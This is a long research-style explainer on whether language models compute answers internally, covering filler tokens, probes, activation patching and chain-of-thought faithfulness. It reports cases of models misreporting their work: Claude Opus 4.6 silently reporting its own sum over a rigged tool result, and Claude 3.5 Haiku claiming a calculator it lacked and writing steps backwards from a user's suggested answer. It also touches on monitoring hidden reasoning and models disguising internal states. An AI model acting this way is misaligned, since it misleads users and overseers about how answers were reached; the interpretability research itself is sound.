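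A model could get 9!/7! = 72 by recalling the ratio, dividing 362,880 by 5,040, or cancelling the common factors and multiplying 9 × 8, so the answer alone doesn't show which method it used. A correct answer of 18,632 for 137!/135! would be strong evidence for cancelling, because 137! has 235 digits. The example 6!/4! = 30 is more convenient for examining a model's internals, because the two factorials, 720 and 24, are single tokens in newer Llama models, and a model that cancels can get the answer without computing either.

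Redefining the factorial symbol would make recall visible. The prompt could say that n! now means the product of n, n − 3, n − 6 and so on, as long as the numbers stay positive. Then

11! = 11 × 8 × 5 × 2 = 880

whereas the ordinary factorial is 39,916,800. If the prompt changes the steps from 3 to 4, the answer should become 11 × 7 × 3 = 231.

Earlier experiments suggest some precautions for this test. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task that redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. In over half of the model families tested, the largest model scored at or below chance, although the smallest had done better. In *MatheMagic*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and found that models often went back to the usual ones. Qwen2.5-72B did much better when the prompt stated the new rule (81.7%) than when it had to infer the rule from eight examples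 (40.9%), so the test should state the rule. These models could write out their steps, and they may well do worse when they have to answer directly. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the ordinary answer was still right in about 20% of their problems. Under the new factorial rule, it is still right for 1! and 2!, so the test should leave them out.

A random cubic at an unusual point could then test a longer calculation. For example, 2x³ − 21x² − 198x + 8 equals 399 at x = 17. The terms are

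9,826 − 6,069 − 3,366 + 8 = 399

and Horner's rule gives

2 × 17 − 21 = 13

13 × 17 − 198 = 23

23 × 17 + 8 = 399

The large terms nearly cancel, so rough estimates fail. Rounding each term to the nearest thousand gives 10,000 − 6,000 − 3,000 = 1,000. The last digits of the terms show that the answer ends in 9, but not how large it is.

| Prompt | Recall | Shortcuts | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
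| 9!/7! | 72, if the model has seen it | A number of plausible size | 72 |
| 11! with the new meaning | 39,916,800 | Perhaps a number that ends in 0 | 880 |
| The cubic at x = 17 | No stored answer | A number that ends in 9, often of the wrong size | 399 |
| The cubic with 20x² instead of 21x² | No stored answer, or still 399 | A number that ends in 8, often of the wrong size | 688 |
| The cubic with −8 instead of +8 | No stored answer, or still 399 | A number of about the right size | 383 |

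Wrong answers would also be informative, although their digits need careful interpretation. Deng and colleagues found that models have trouble with middle digits, and the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that models can get the first digit right and the last digit wrong. An answer such as 379 would suggest a shortcut but not prove one.

Even hundreds of correct answers to such cubics could come from rough rules, so the next step would be to change the intermediate values inside the model. If the model follows Horner's rule, replacing 13 with 14 should change the answer to 688, just as changing 21x² to 20x² in the prompt would. Replacing 23 with 24 should change it to 416.

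A design from *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* makes this more convincing by using pairs of problems with the same answer but different intermediate values. The cubic 2x³ − 21x² − 197x − 9 also equals 399 at x = 17, but its last bracket is 24 instead of 23, since 24 × 17 − 9 = 399. If researchers move the 24 into the original problem, a model that uses it should output 24 × 17 + 8 = 416. Neither problem has that answer, so the swap can't have copied it from the other problem. If the swap transferred only a finished answer, the model would still output 399.

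Changing 13 or 23 would not affect a model that calculates term by term, because it never computes those numbers. Both methods reach 391 before adding 8 if the model adds the terms in order, so replacing 391 with 392 should give 400 with either method. If that also failed, the model might be adding the terms in another order, or the researchers might not have found how it represents the number.

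## Do tokens without content let a model compute more?

To give a model more room to calculate without letting it write any steps, researchers can put filler tokens between the question and the answer. A prompt might read "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 = . . . . . . . . . . Answer:". The dots are the same for every question, so they contain no information about this one. If they still make answers more accurate, the improvement must come from something other than written steps.

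### Wider layers, but no more of them

The network treats a dot like any other token, so each dot's vector passes through every layer and can take in information from the question. The network can then use these stored vectors when it produces the answer. In a network with 60 layers, 100 dots add 6,000 applications of a layer.

Filler tokens don't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps. If the model computes a value at one dot in layer 30, later positions can use it only from layer 31 on. The next dot enters the bottom layer as a plain dot, regardless of what the model has computed. If the model instead writes an intermediate result, such as 21, that number enters at the bottom layer and every layer can use it. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* compares filler to making the layers bigger and a chain of thought to adding layers.

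Filler tokens, such as dots, give each layer more positions to compute at, which helps when a problem splits into independent parts. For 8!, the model could compute 1 × 2, 3 × 4, 5 × 6 and 7 × 8 at four dots in the same layers. Filler tokens might even help with a long chain of steps, if spreading each step over several positions lets the model finish it in fewer layers. If each step took three layers instead of five, ten steps would fit into 30 layers instead of 50.

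Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, point out that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if the number of filler tokens grows polynomially with input length. So, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, filler can't remove the limit that Feng and colleagues proved for nested brackets. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) also concludes that filler doesn't help with inherently serial tasks, because the content of the filler tokens is fixed in advance.

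Filler lets transformers compute more within TC0. Pfau and colleagues left open how much more, and *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with enough filler can compute everything in the class. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) prove that narrow transformers with bounded-precision numbers can compute some functions only with filler. They also trained two-layer transformers to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, which the models learned with filler but apparently couldn't learn without it.

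### No benefit in 2023, a proof of concept in 2024

The first tests on commercial models mostly found no benefit from filler tokens. According to a summary by Pfau and colleagues, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. An informal test in 2023 found a gain of about 10 percentage points for GPT-4 on school word problems, but no clear gain on the other tasks it was tested on.

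Pfau and colleagues then showed that a transformer can learn to use dots. In their main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list such as 01, 10, 73, 27 and must decide whether any three entries add up to zero modulo 10 in each digit place. Here the last three do, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. A four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without dots it did poorly, even after five times as many training steps.

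The task suits filler tokens because it can be split into separate checks. Each dot can add one pair of entries, the next layer can search for a third entry that completes the sum, and the answer position then only has to check whether any dot found one.

The models needed specific training to use the dots, though. Their training data mixed rows of dots with written solutions that listed all the pairwise sums, which demonstrated the parallel method. When the written solutions instead chose each step based on the result of the previous one, the models did not learn to use the dots. Most solutions in ordinary text are of this second kind, so there was little reason to expect language models to learn the skill from it.

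### From 45% to 51%

By December 2025, several large models had learned to use filler tokens. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems, about 600 of them from an American middle-school contest and most of the others from Hungarian high-school contests. The prompt included ten solved examples, and the model had to answer immediately.

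Opus got 45% of the problems right, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. Dots and lorem ipsum worked about as well as the numbers, and stating the question five times also gave 51%. On 600 computer-generated expressions with five to seven operations, counting to 100 raised accuracy from 47% to 59%.

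Unlike empty filler, a repeated question lets the model use the whole question as it processes each word of the second copy. In the first copy, it processes the early words without the later ones, because attention only covers earlier text. This advantage may be why repetition helped some weaker models more than counting did.

The gains are small compared with those from written reasoning, which let Opus solve 91% of the same competition problems. Greenblatt estimates that repetition multiplies a model's time horizon by about 1.3 once the model can use it at all. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained nothing from repetition or filler. Counting to 100 as filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the generated expressions from 53% to 32%, although repeating the question raised it from 53% to 68%.

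### Is the filler only a cue?

The prompt told the model that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem. A reader objected that this might simply signal that a correct answer was expected, so that the model tried a more careful approach. Greenblatt tested the objection by changing the explanation and the filler separately:

| Prompt for Opus 4.5 | Correct |
|---|---|
| No filler, no explanation | 45.2% |
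| Filler, with the usual explanation | 51.1% |
| Filler, without an explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| Explanation, but no filler | 45.8% |

The filler itself accounts for nearly all of the gain, but its place in the prompt matters too. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested Opus 4.5 on products of two four-digit numbers. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised accuracy from 72% to 81%, but repeating it before the question raised accuracy only to 73%. If the filler acted only as a general signal to be careful, it should help in both places. Tokens before the question can't attend to it, so the difference is what one would expect if the filler positions compute something about the question.

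In other models, filler has effects unrelated to such computation. Adding a list of animal names after the question reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on these products from 91% to zero, because the model stopped using the short answer format and wrote long replies. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) also found that the best type and amount of filler varied among smaller open models answering multiple-choice questions.

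A higher score with filler is weak evidence of hidden computation unless someone also examines what the filler positions contain. In a prompt without example questions, counting raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on the products from 57.3% to 60.9%. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, accuracy was still 60.7%. Those positions couldn't have computed anything about the question without access to it, so the gain must have come from something else, such as a change in how the model distributes its attention.

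### Equations solved over a row of dots

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, did this with two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Of their four tasks, the closest to evaluating an expression is a small system of equations with meaningless variable names. In one example, bec is 50, cad is 2 × bec − 21, and the question asks for 2 × cad − 29. The values on the way are

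50 → 100 → 79 → 158 → 129

Other variables, such as aba = 93, don't affect the answer, so the model has to find the relevant ones. The names and numbers are random, so the model is very unlikely to be recalling a stored answer. The table shows accuracy with and without filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |
| A fact plus a number (the age at which Mozart died, plus 93) | 54% → 72% | not tested |
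| The sum of two elements' atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter in the name of a capital or an element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |

Kimi K2 was tested on slightly easier equations, so the two models' scores on that task aren't comparable. Filler made of dots, numbers or letters helped about equally when it came in a regular order, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question didn't help.

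Kimi K2.5, a successor that its developer trained to reason in writing, was tested with its written reasoning suppressed, and supplying filler raised its score on the equations from 31% to 46%. It also improved when it produced the filler itself, from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with 25 counting tokens. These figures exclude the 29% of attempts in which it didn't follow the format. But Qwen 3 480B gained a little on the letter task and nothing on addition.

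Filler roughly doubled both models' accuracy on the equations without adding any layers, so a shortage of layers can't by itself explain the wrong direct answers that filler corrected.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see where DeepSeek V3 forms the values, combining readings from 500 equation problems in each of three conditions. Without filler, the values formed at the answer position, with the early ones in lower layers and the later ones in higher layers. With 25 dots as filler, the values were spread across the dots, but the early ones still formed in lower layers than the later ones. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

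So the row of dots resembles an ordinary forward pass stretched over more positions much more than it resembles a written solution. This fits the theory, because a dot can't feed 79 back into the first layer for the next step. Brauer and colleagues caution that they compared the patterns by eye and on only one task.

They also measured attention on the simpler task of adding a number to a fact. Without filler, the answer position directed up to 16% of its attention to the question. Adding filler dots reduced that share to 3% or 4% at the same layer, while the dots received 13% if there were ten of them and 18% if there were 100. The dots attended to the question, so the model seems to pass information from the question to the dots and then to the answer.

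### Moving the stored states to another problem

To test whether the answer depends on the dots, Brauer and colleagues used a form of activation patching. They ran the model on pairs of equation problems with the same operations but different values, then replaced the stored vectors at the 100 dots of one problem with those from the other, the donor. For the example above, a donor might have bec = 51, which makes cad 81 and the answer 133. If the answer depended only on the dots, the model should now answer 133 instead of 129.

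Across 409 pairs, the donor's answer rose from about 236th place to about 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model changed its answer in 34.7% of cases, but it gave the donor's answer in only 6.4% of all cases and some third number in about 28%. On the task with one fact, it gave the donor's answer more often, in 13% of cases.

These results show that the dots influence the answer in a way specific to the problem, but rarely determine it alone. The network can still attend to the original question at the answer position, so it may repeat part of the computation there and mix the two problems. That would explain the many answers that match neither problem.

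The experiment on equations also can't show which value had the effect. Problems with different values of cad also have different values of bec, so the dots might have passed on a copy of the 51 rather than the calculated 81.

A more precise test used sums of two atomic numbers, with pairs of problems that shared one of the elements. In DeepSeek V3, the first number was readable with the logit lens at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Replacing the vectors at only those 12 raised the donor's answer by 65 places, nearly as much as replacing all 53 (70 places). Replacing the other 41 raised it by 12 places and never switched the answer completely. Results for the second number were similar. This links the effect to the positions where the numbers are readable. However, even replacing all 53 vectors switched the answer completely in only 7% of pairs for the first number and 3% for the second.

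### Recovering the values without knowing them

The measurements of where a value appears require a researcher who already knows the value. Someone who monitors a model usually doesn't, so Brauer and colleagues built a procedure that starts from the internal states alone:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network.
2. Subtract each token's average score over all the problems, which removes tokens that always rank high.
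3. Add up what remains across layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest tokens.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about.

The judge doesn't see the question or the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, its first two guesses included the correct intermediate value (or both values, for sums of two facts) in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model. Without a judge, the top two tokens of the relevant kind included the correct value or values in 35% to 85% of cases. These figures cover only problems that the model answered correctly.

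To check that the judge wasn't just guessing, the researchers gave it the list from a different problem, and its accuracy fell to around 1%. On sums of two atomic numbers, they also tried keeping only the numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists. Accuracy fell from 82% to 36%, about the same as without a judge. When they instead replaced only the two correct numbers with random ones, accuracy fell to 39%.

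Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge picks out values in the list and doesn't supply them itself. The last control only partly supports this. The judge still names both numbers in 39% of cases after they are removed, so it must often be working them out from the elements' names in the list. Those names were in the question, so finding them at the dots doesn't show that the model had retrieved the atomic numbers.

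The equations avoid this problem because the judge can't get any help from meaningless names. The judge added almost nothing for the equations, and the value of the middle variable was still among the top two numbers in 82% of cases. The next table shows how often each value was among the top five.

| Value | In the example | Among the top five numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 50 | 22% |
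| First product | 100 | 42% |
| Middle variable | 79 | 95% |
| Second product | 158 | 86% |
| Answer | 129 | 65% |

The starting number is written in the prompt, yet it is the hardest to find, while the two values that the model has to calculate in the middle of the chain are the easiest. This makes it less likely that the transplants worked only by moving a copy of the starting number. It doesn't exclude that explanation, because a copied number can be present in a form that the logit lens misses, as a digit was for the standard probes in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*

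When the middle variable wasn't ranked first, the second product usually was, so the procedure tends to fail by returning the value from a neighbouring step.

### How far do these results reach?

Brauer and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that break down into steps with nameable results, and the tasks gave the models no incentive to hide their calculations. The logit lens can't show a quantity that doesn't correspond to a word or number in the vocabulary. The procedure might also fail on a model that had learned to disguise its internal states.

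The experiments covered two models in depth and a third on one task, mostly using versions compressed to save memory. On sums of two atomic numbers, a less compressed version of DeepSeek V3 gave similar results, and so did the Jacobian lens, so the main pattern is unlikely to come from the compression or the choice of lens.

The rule that filler adds no serial depth does not hold for every architecture. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) modifies pretrained language models to carry an internal state from one token to the next, so they can compute one step after another across a row of filler tokens. After training with filler in place of part of the written reasoning, the modified model scored 10 percentage points higher with filler than without it. A model with the same training but no carried state scored lower with filler. Setting the carried state to zero at the filler positions removed the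 modified model's gain.

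## Does the model have its answer before it writes the steps?

A model that can compute intermediate values over a row of dots might also compute them while it reads the question. If it then writes "B = 5" in its chain of thought, it may have computed the 5 already, or it may be adding 2 and 3 for the first time, and the text is the same in both cases. Researchers therefore look for the 5 in the model's internal states before the chain of thought begins, and test whether the answer depends on that internal value.

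### One task, two conclusions

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, gave models short systems of equations such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

Three solved examples in the prompt showed the model how to write the solution. The model first repeats both equations and gives the value of B ("B = 5"). Then it repeats the equation for A, substitutes 5 for B ("A = 1 + 5") and gives the answer, 6.

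Letters, numbers and signs vary from problem to problem, but every value is a single digit. B takes one operation to compute and A takes two. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position, on 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000. They counted a value as computed once a probe at some layer predicted it with more than 90% accuracy.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe could predict B with 99.7% accuracy before the model had written anything, but A with only 54.7%. Probe accuracy at that stage exceeded 90% for B in eight of the nine models compared, and for A in none. The researchers concluded that models solve the simple parts while reading the problem and the rest while writing the steps.

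The March 2026 version has a new title, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, and a different conclusion. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) now argue that models compute even B only while writing the steps.

| Probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| B, before the chain | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| A, before the chain | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| B, inside the chain | 100% | 100% |
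| A, inside the chain | 100% | 97.4% |

Both versions use the same model and task. The important change is how the researchers divided the problems between training and testing the probes. In the 2026 version, no sum occurs in both the training and test problems. The 2024 version mentions no such rule, and only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit result. Each would have occurred about 90 times on average in the 10,000 training problems.

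A probe trained many times on "2 + 3" can learn to match the network's state for that expression to 5, even if the network has never added the two numbers, because the state only has to identify the expression. A probe that was never trained on "2 + 3" has to rely on something that this state shares with the states for other expressions equal to 5, such as "1 + 4" and "7 − 2".

With the new split, no model came near 90% for B before the chain. Scores ranged from 28.9% for Mistral-Nemo to 67.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. For A, five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8%, which suggests that their probes always predicted the most common digit. Inside the chain, Qwen2.5-7B's probes reached 95% to 100% for every value that the answer required, at all five levels of difficulty. The probe for B first passed 90% at the token just before the model wrote the 5.

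An accuracy of 50.5% is still well above guessing, so the states contain some information about B early on. In a variant with an unnecessary equation (A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ?), the answer doesn't depend on C, yet before the chain, probe accuracy was almost as high for C (43.7%) as for B (47.7%). During the chain, accuracy rose to 100% for B but never exceeded 23.7% for C. The early information therefore looks more like a by-product of reading any equation than early work on the answer.

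### Does the answer follow the question or the chain?

Both versions also use activation patching. In 2024, Kudo and colleagues replaced Qwen's states at B's equation with states from a problem in which B was, say, 2 + 4. When the model wrote its own chain, its answer always changed to match the new problem. But when the researchers supplied the original chain, which included B = 2 + 3, the answer always matched that chain.

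The 2026 experiments all use the second method. The researchers kept the text of the chain fixed, replaced the states for one equation four layers at a time, and recorded the next digit the model produced. Replacing states in the chain often changed the final answer, but replacing states in the question had little effect on it. When Qwen wrote the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", it depended on the line "B = 5" and hardly at all on the "B = 2 + 3" before it. It apparently copied the written result instead of adding the numbers again.

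Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chains are faithful, and they have good evidence that the answer depends on the written steps. But because they fixed the text, the model couldn't write a different chain, so the experiment can't show whether an early sub-answer would have influenced what the model wrote. They say this question is outside the scope of their study.

The written steps can also differ from the internal state. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong value for B, the probes had often shown the right value a few tokens earlier. The researchers don't know what causes the switch.

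### Replacing everything between B and the answer

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin re-tested the 2026 conclusion on Qwen2.5-7B, using the protocol for telling a computed value from copies of the numbers used to compute it. The weaker tests suggested that Qwen has B before it writes the chain. A standard probe read B at that point with 64% accuracy, somewhat better than in the original study. The model's internal states also combined the two numbers in B's equation in a way that separate copies couldn't explain. But the test of whether the states depended on whether the operation was plus or minus gave unclear results at every position.

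For direct answers, Merin then used a method that doesn't require knowing how the network represents B. Take two problems with the same answer:

A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2 (B is 5, A is 6)

A = 2 + B, B = 2 + 2 (B is 4, A is 6)

Five tokens separate the end of B's equation from the position where the model produces the answer: the semicolon, the letter and question mark of the question, and the "A" and "=" that the model has to complete. Merin copied the whole states at all five tokens, after every layer, from the second problem into the first. If these states contain a finished value of B, the model should add the second problem's 4 to the first problem's 1 and answer 5, which is not the correct answer to either problem.

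This happened in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, with 1,000 pairs tested for each of two types. Replacing the state at the number that differed between the problems (the 3 in this example) produced the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs. So the model doesn't work out B at its equation and carry it forward to the answer. It seems to go back to the original numbers late in the network, since their tokens still affect the answer through layer 23 of 28.

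However, two problems with the same answer can't show whether the model has the answer early, because a 6 already held in the states would look the same in both. Merin therefore also used pairs with different answers but the same number added to B. Replacing the five states in these pairs gave the other problem's answer about 8% of the time, which is above zero but below the 10% Merin required. Most of the effect came from the final equals sign, right before the answer, so even if the effect reflects a finished answer, the model did not have that answer long before writing it.

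A probe can mislead. Before the model gave a direct answer, a probe at the last token of the question predicted B with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common digit. But replacing the whole state at that token changed none of the answers.

When the model writes a chain, the protocol can't determine whether it already has its answer. In the original format, the chain repeats "B = 2 + 3" before it gives the 5, so the model can reread the numbers in its own text. Replacing the earlier states never changed the written B in a check of 40 pairs, but this would be expected whether or not the model had B beforehand. In a shorter format, where the model writes only "B = 5, A = 6", replacing the state at the end of B's equation changed the written B in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the copied digit in that state did so just as often, so the effect isn't evidence that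 the model had already computed the sum.

The re-test covers one of the nine models and one of the five levels. It casts doubt on the 2024 conclusion and fits the 2026 one, but it doesn't rule out that Qwen has some form of B before it starts writing the steps.

### Planning which quantities to compute

A model that computes values as it writes may still have determined beforehand which values to compute. Tian Ye, Zicheng Xu, Yuanzhi Li and Allen-Zhu examined this in *Grade-School Math and the Hidden Reasoning Process* (2024). They trained small GPT-2-style transformers from scratch, mostly with 12 layers, on artificial word problems about things like the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school. The sentences came in random order, and many of the quantities were irrelevant to the question. All arithmetic was modulo 23, and the training solutions computed only what the question required.

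The models solved 99% of new problems of the same kind and almost never computed anything unnecessary. Suppose that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y. The shortest solution computes X, then Y, and skips E. To choose X as its first step, a model has to trace the dependencies back from Y before it writes anything.

Probes found this plan in the internal states at the end of the question, before the model wrote any of the solution. They predicted whether the model would need a given quantity with 99.8% accuracy on problems with 15 operations, the most in that training set, and 94.7% on problems with 23. The internal states also encoded which quantities depended on which others, including quantities irrelevant to the question.

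Some mistakes were also visible in advance. When a model computed a quantity it didn't need, the probe had already misclassified that quantity as necessary in more than half of the cases. This is a correlation, and Kudo and colleagues point out that the study did not test cause and effect, for example by changing the plan inside the network to see whether the solution changed.

The study also can't show whether the model had worked out the numbers themselves early. The researchers trained the value probes to give a number only for quantities the solution had already reached, and to output "not yet known" for all others. The probes would therefore have missed any number the model had worked out in advance.

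All of these findings about internal states come from small models trained only on such problems. The researchers also gave similar problems to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which made some of the same mistakes, but they had no access to those models' internal states. They do not claim that their findings apply directly to large general models.

### A tool returns 492

In at least one documented case, a large model had its answer early and kept to it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A user posed a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked the model to solve it by running code. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

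The researchers first examined the case with a natural language autoencoder, which has two modules that start as copies of the model. One turns an internal vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Both are trained to make the rebuilt vector match the original. According to the descriptions, Opus had calculated 491 before it called the tool and later used that result instead of the tool's.

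These descriptions often contain invented details, so the researchers checked this account with an attribution graph, the kind of feature graph used for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and another for numbers ending in 92 was active while it read the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but the feature for 91 had more influence. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers take this to mean that the model registered the conflict at that point, not that it had planned to deceive.

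This is a single transcript, and the features identify only the last two digits. The prompt was also unusual in telling the model that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, although it also told the model to report results accurately. Still, two rather different methods both indicate that Opus did the sum while reading, even though its instructions were to leave the sum to the tool.

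By contrast, Qwen always followed the written chain over the altered states from the question in the 2024 patching experiment. Opus is a much larger model, its early answer was correct, and the conflicting number came from a tool rather than a chain of thought. Any of these differences might explain the contrasting results.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A model can also have its answer before it writes the steps because the user has supplied it. In the study that traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model also had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. Haiku can't calculate such a cosine directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The real cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755.

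According to the attribution graph, Haiku got the 0.8 by dividing the 4 in the user's message by the 5 it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku consistently wrote steps that led to the new one.

Haiku's account of 36 + 59 came after its answer, but here the false step comes before the answer, so a reader would expect it to help produce the answer, and it may. If someone changed the written 0.8 to 0.6, Haiku might well answer 3. A test like the one on Qwen would then show that the answer depends on the chain, but would not show that Haiku had written the 0.8 to fit the answer.

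For comparison, Haiku was also asked to find the cosine without a suggested answer. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed a guess and no sign of a real calculation, although such graphs are incomplete and may have missed something. When Haiku was asked for the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it taking the square root of 64. It always got 8 for this step and then the correct result, whatever answer the user suggested, despite some second-guessing.

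The researchers chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they might find, so the examples show that a model can reason backwards but not how often it does. Their method also couldn't explain why Haiku attends to the suggestion.

### When do the steps do the work?

Whether a model has its answer before it writes the steps depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At each point in a model's chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict its final answer by using a probe that draws on all the tokens so far, by cutting the chain off and making the model answer at once, and by asking a second model whether the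 text so far pointed to an answer.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the second model, which saw only the text, caught up later. The models in effect had an answer at the start, but the steps they wrote did not show it until later. On the science questions, all three methods started close to chance and improved as the chain went on.

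The researchers measured the contrast as the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the second model's. A value near zero means that the internal answer and the text developed together. DeepSeek-R1 had a value of 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS had values of 0.435 and 0.227, so difficulty mattered less for that model. Stopping the chain as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. Even when a model uses the steps to reach its answer, it can therefore keep writing after the answer is settled.

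How difficult a question is depends on the model. On the same recall questions, probes could read the full DeepSeek-R1's answer early in the chain. For the smallest model in the family, with 1.5 billion parameters, probe accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. A small model may need to write out the same kind of explanation that is largely unnecessary for a large one.

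These tests offer only four possible answers, so an early prediction may reflect a leaning rather than finished reasoning. The same applies to yes-or-no questions. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) looks for early answers to such questions in the model's state at the end of "Let's think step by step:", before it writes any steps. The researchers subtract the average state for "no" answers from the average for "yes" answers, then check how closely a new state points in the resulting direction. According to Kudo and colleagues, Kyle Cox found in 2025 that a probe of the state at the end of the prompt could predict answers to sports questions but struggled with a logical deduction task.

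Serial depth, the number of steps that each depend on the one before, matters separately from difficulty, since an obscure fact may be hard to recall but take only one lookup. If a calculation has more dependent steps than fit into the model's layers, the model can't have completed it before it starts writing the steps, though it may have reached the answer in some other way.

On problems with two operations, Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct value of A 77.8% of the time when it had to answer directly and 99.5% when it could first write the value of B. In both formats, probes read B before the output with almost 70% accuracy, compared with 50.5% when the solved examples in the prompt had full chains. The model may compute more in advance when the examples show that it will write fewer steps, but the evidence for this is only a difference in probe accuracy. Planning also needs depth, even when the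 model writes out its calculations. In experiments by Ye, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, a transformer with 16 narrow layers solved longer problems than one with 4 wide layers and twice as many parameters. They attribute this to the internal steps a model needs to work out what to write next.

A suggested answer can undermine both conditions. Haiku couldn't calculate the cosine, but it didn't need the written steps to reach an answer because the prompt had already supplied one. The square root was easy, and the suggestion didn't change the result. Judging from these two problems, a suggested answer does the most harm when the model can't do the calculation itself. A hard problem is therefore good evidence that the steps produced the answer only if the prompt doesn't suggest one.

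## Can a chain of thought or a proof be read as a record of the reasoning?

Most readers of a model's working see only the text. They can check whether it is valid, meaning that each line follows from the ones before, but this doesn't tell them whether it is faithful in either of the two senses introduced earlier, dependence and completeness. Those are facts about the model, and a valid derivation can lack both.

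### A valid proof with a missing calculation

Suppose someone asks a model to show that 17 is the only real solution of 2x³ − 21x² − 198x − 391 = 0, and the model writes:

1. Let p(x) = 2x³ − 21x² − 198x − 391. Then p(17) = 0.
2. Therefore p(x) = (x − 17)(2x² + 13x + 23).
3. The discriminant of the quadratic factor is 13² − 4 × 2 × 23 = −15. It is negative, so the factor has no real roots.
4. So 17 is the only real solution.

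The proof is valid. Line 1 gives a value without the calculation, but anyone can supply it: 9,826 − 6,069 − 3,366 − 391 = 0. Mathematicians routinely leave out such calculations.

The four lines of the proof don't show how the model got the zero. It could have used Horner's rule, computing 2 × 17 − 21 = 13, then 13 × 17 − 198 = 23, then 23 × 17 − 391 = 0. It would then already have had most of line 2, where 13 and 23 appear as coefficients. It could instead have added up the four terms. Or it could have written "= 0" without evaluating anything, because the question already names 17 as a solution and proofs of this kind usually begin that way.

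Logical dependence is also different from causal dependence. A reader who multiplies out line 2 has confirmed that p(17) = 0, so the argument doesn't need line 1. But line 1 may have led the model to write line 2. To test this, a researcher could change line 1 to "p(17) = 5" and let the model continue. If it still wrote the same factorisation, line 2 would not causally depend on line 1, even though both original lines are true.

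Barez and colleagues use a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 to show how these properties come apart. The hypotenuse is 13 and the perimeter 30. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy the 32 into its last step and never mention where it came from. The steps about the hypotenuse are then correct, but they aren't the reason for the answer. In another version, the model works out the hypotenuse as 16 and later adds 13 without comment. Here a reader can tell from the text alone that something is missing, since the 13 must have come from somewhere. (It may well be recall, because 5, 12, 13 is the second most famous right triangle there is.)

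Hidden steps are rarely that easy to spot. Barez and colleagues say that one can detect a shortcut behind a coherent text only by looking inside the model. They treat such a text as only incomplete, calling it "lossy, not false". That description fits line 1 if the model evaluated the polynomial, but it fits less well if the model wrote the zero because the question implied it.

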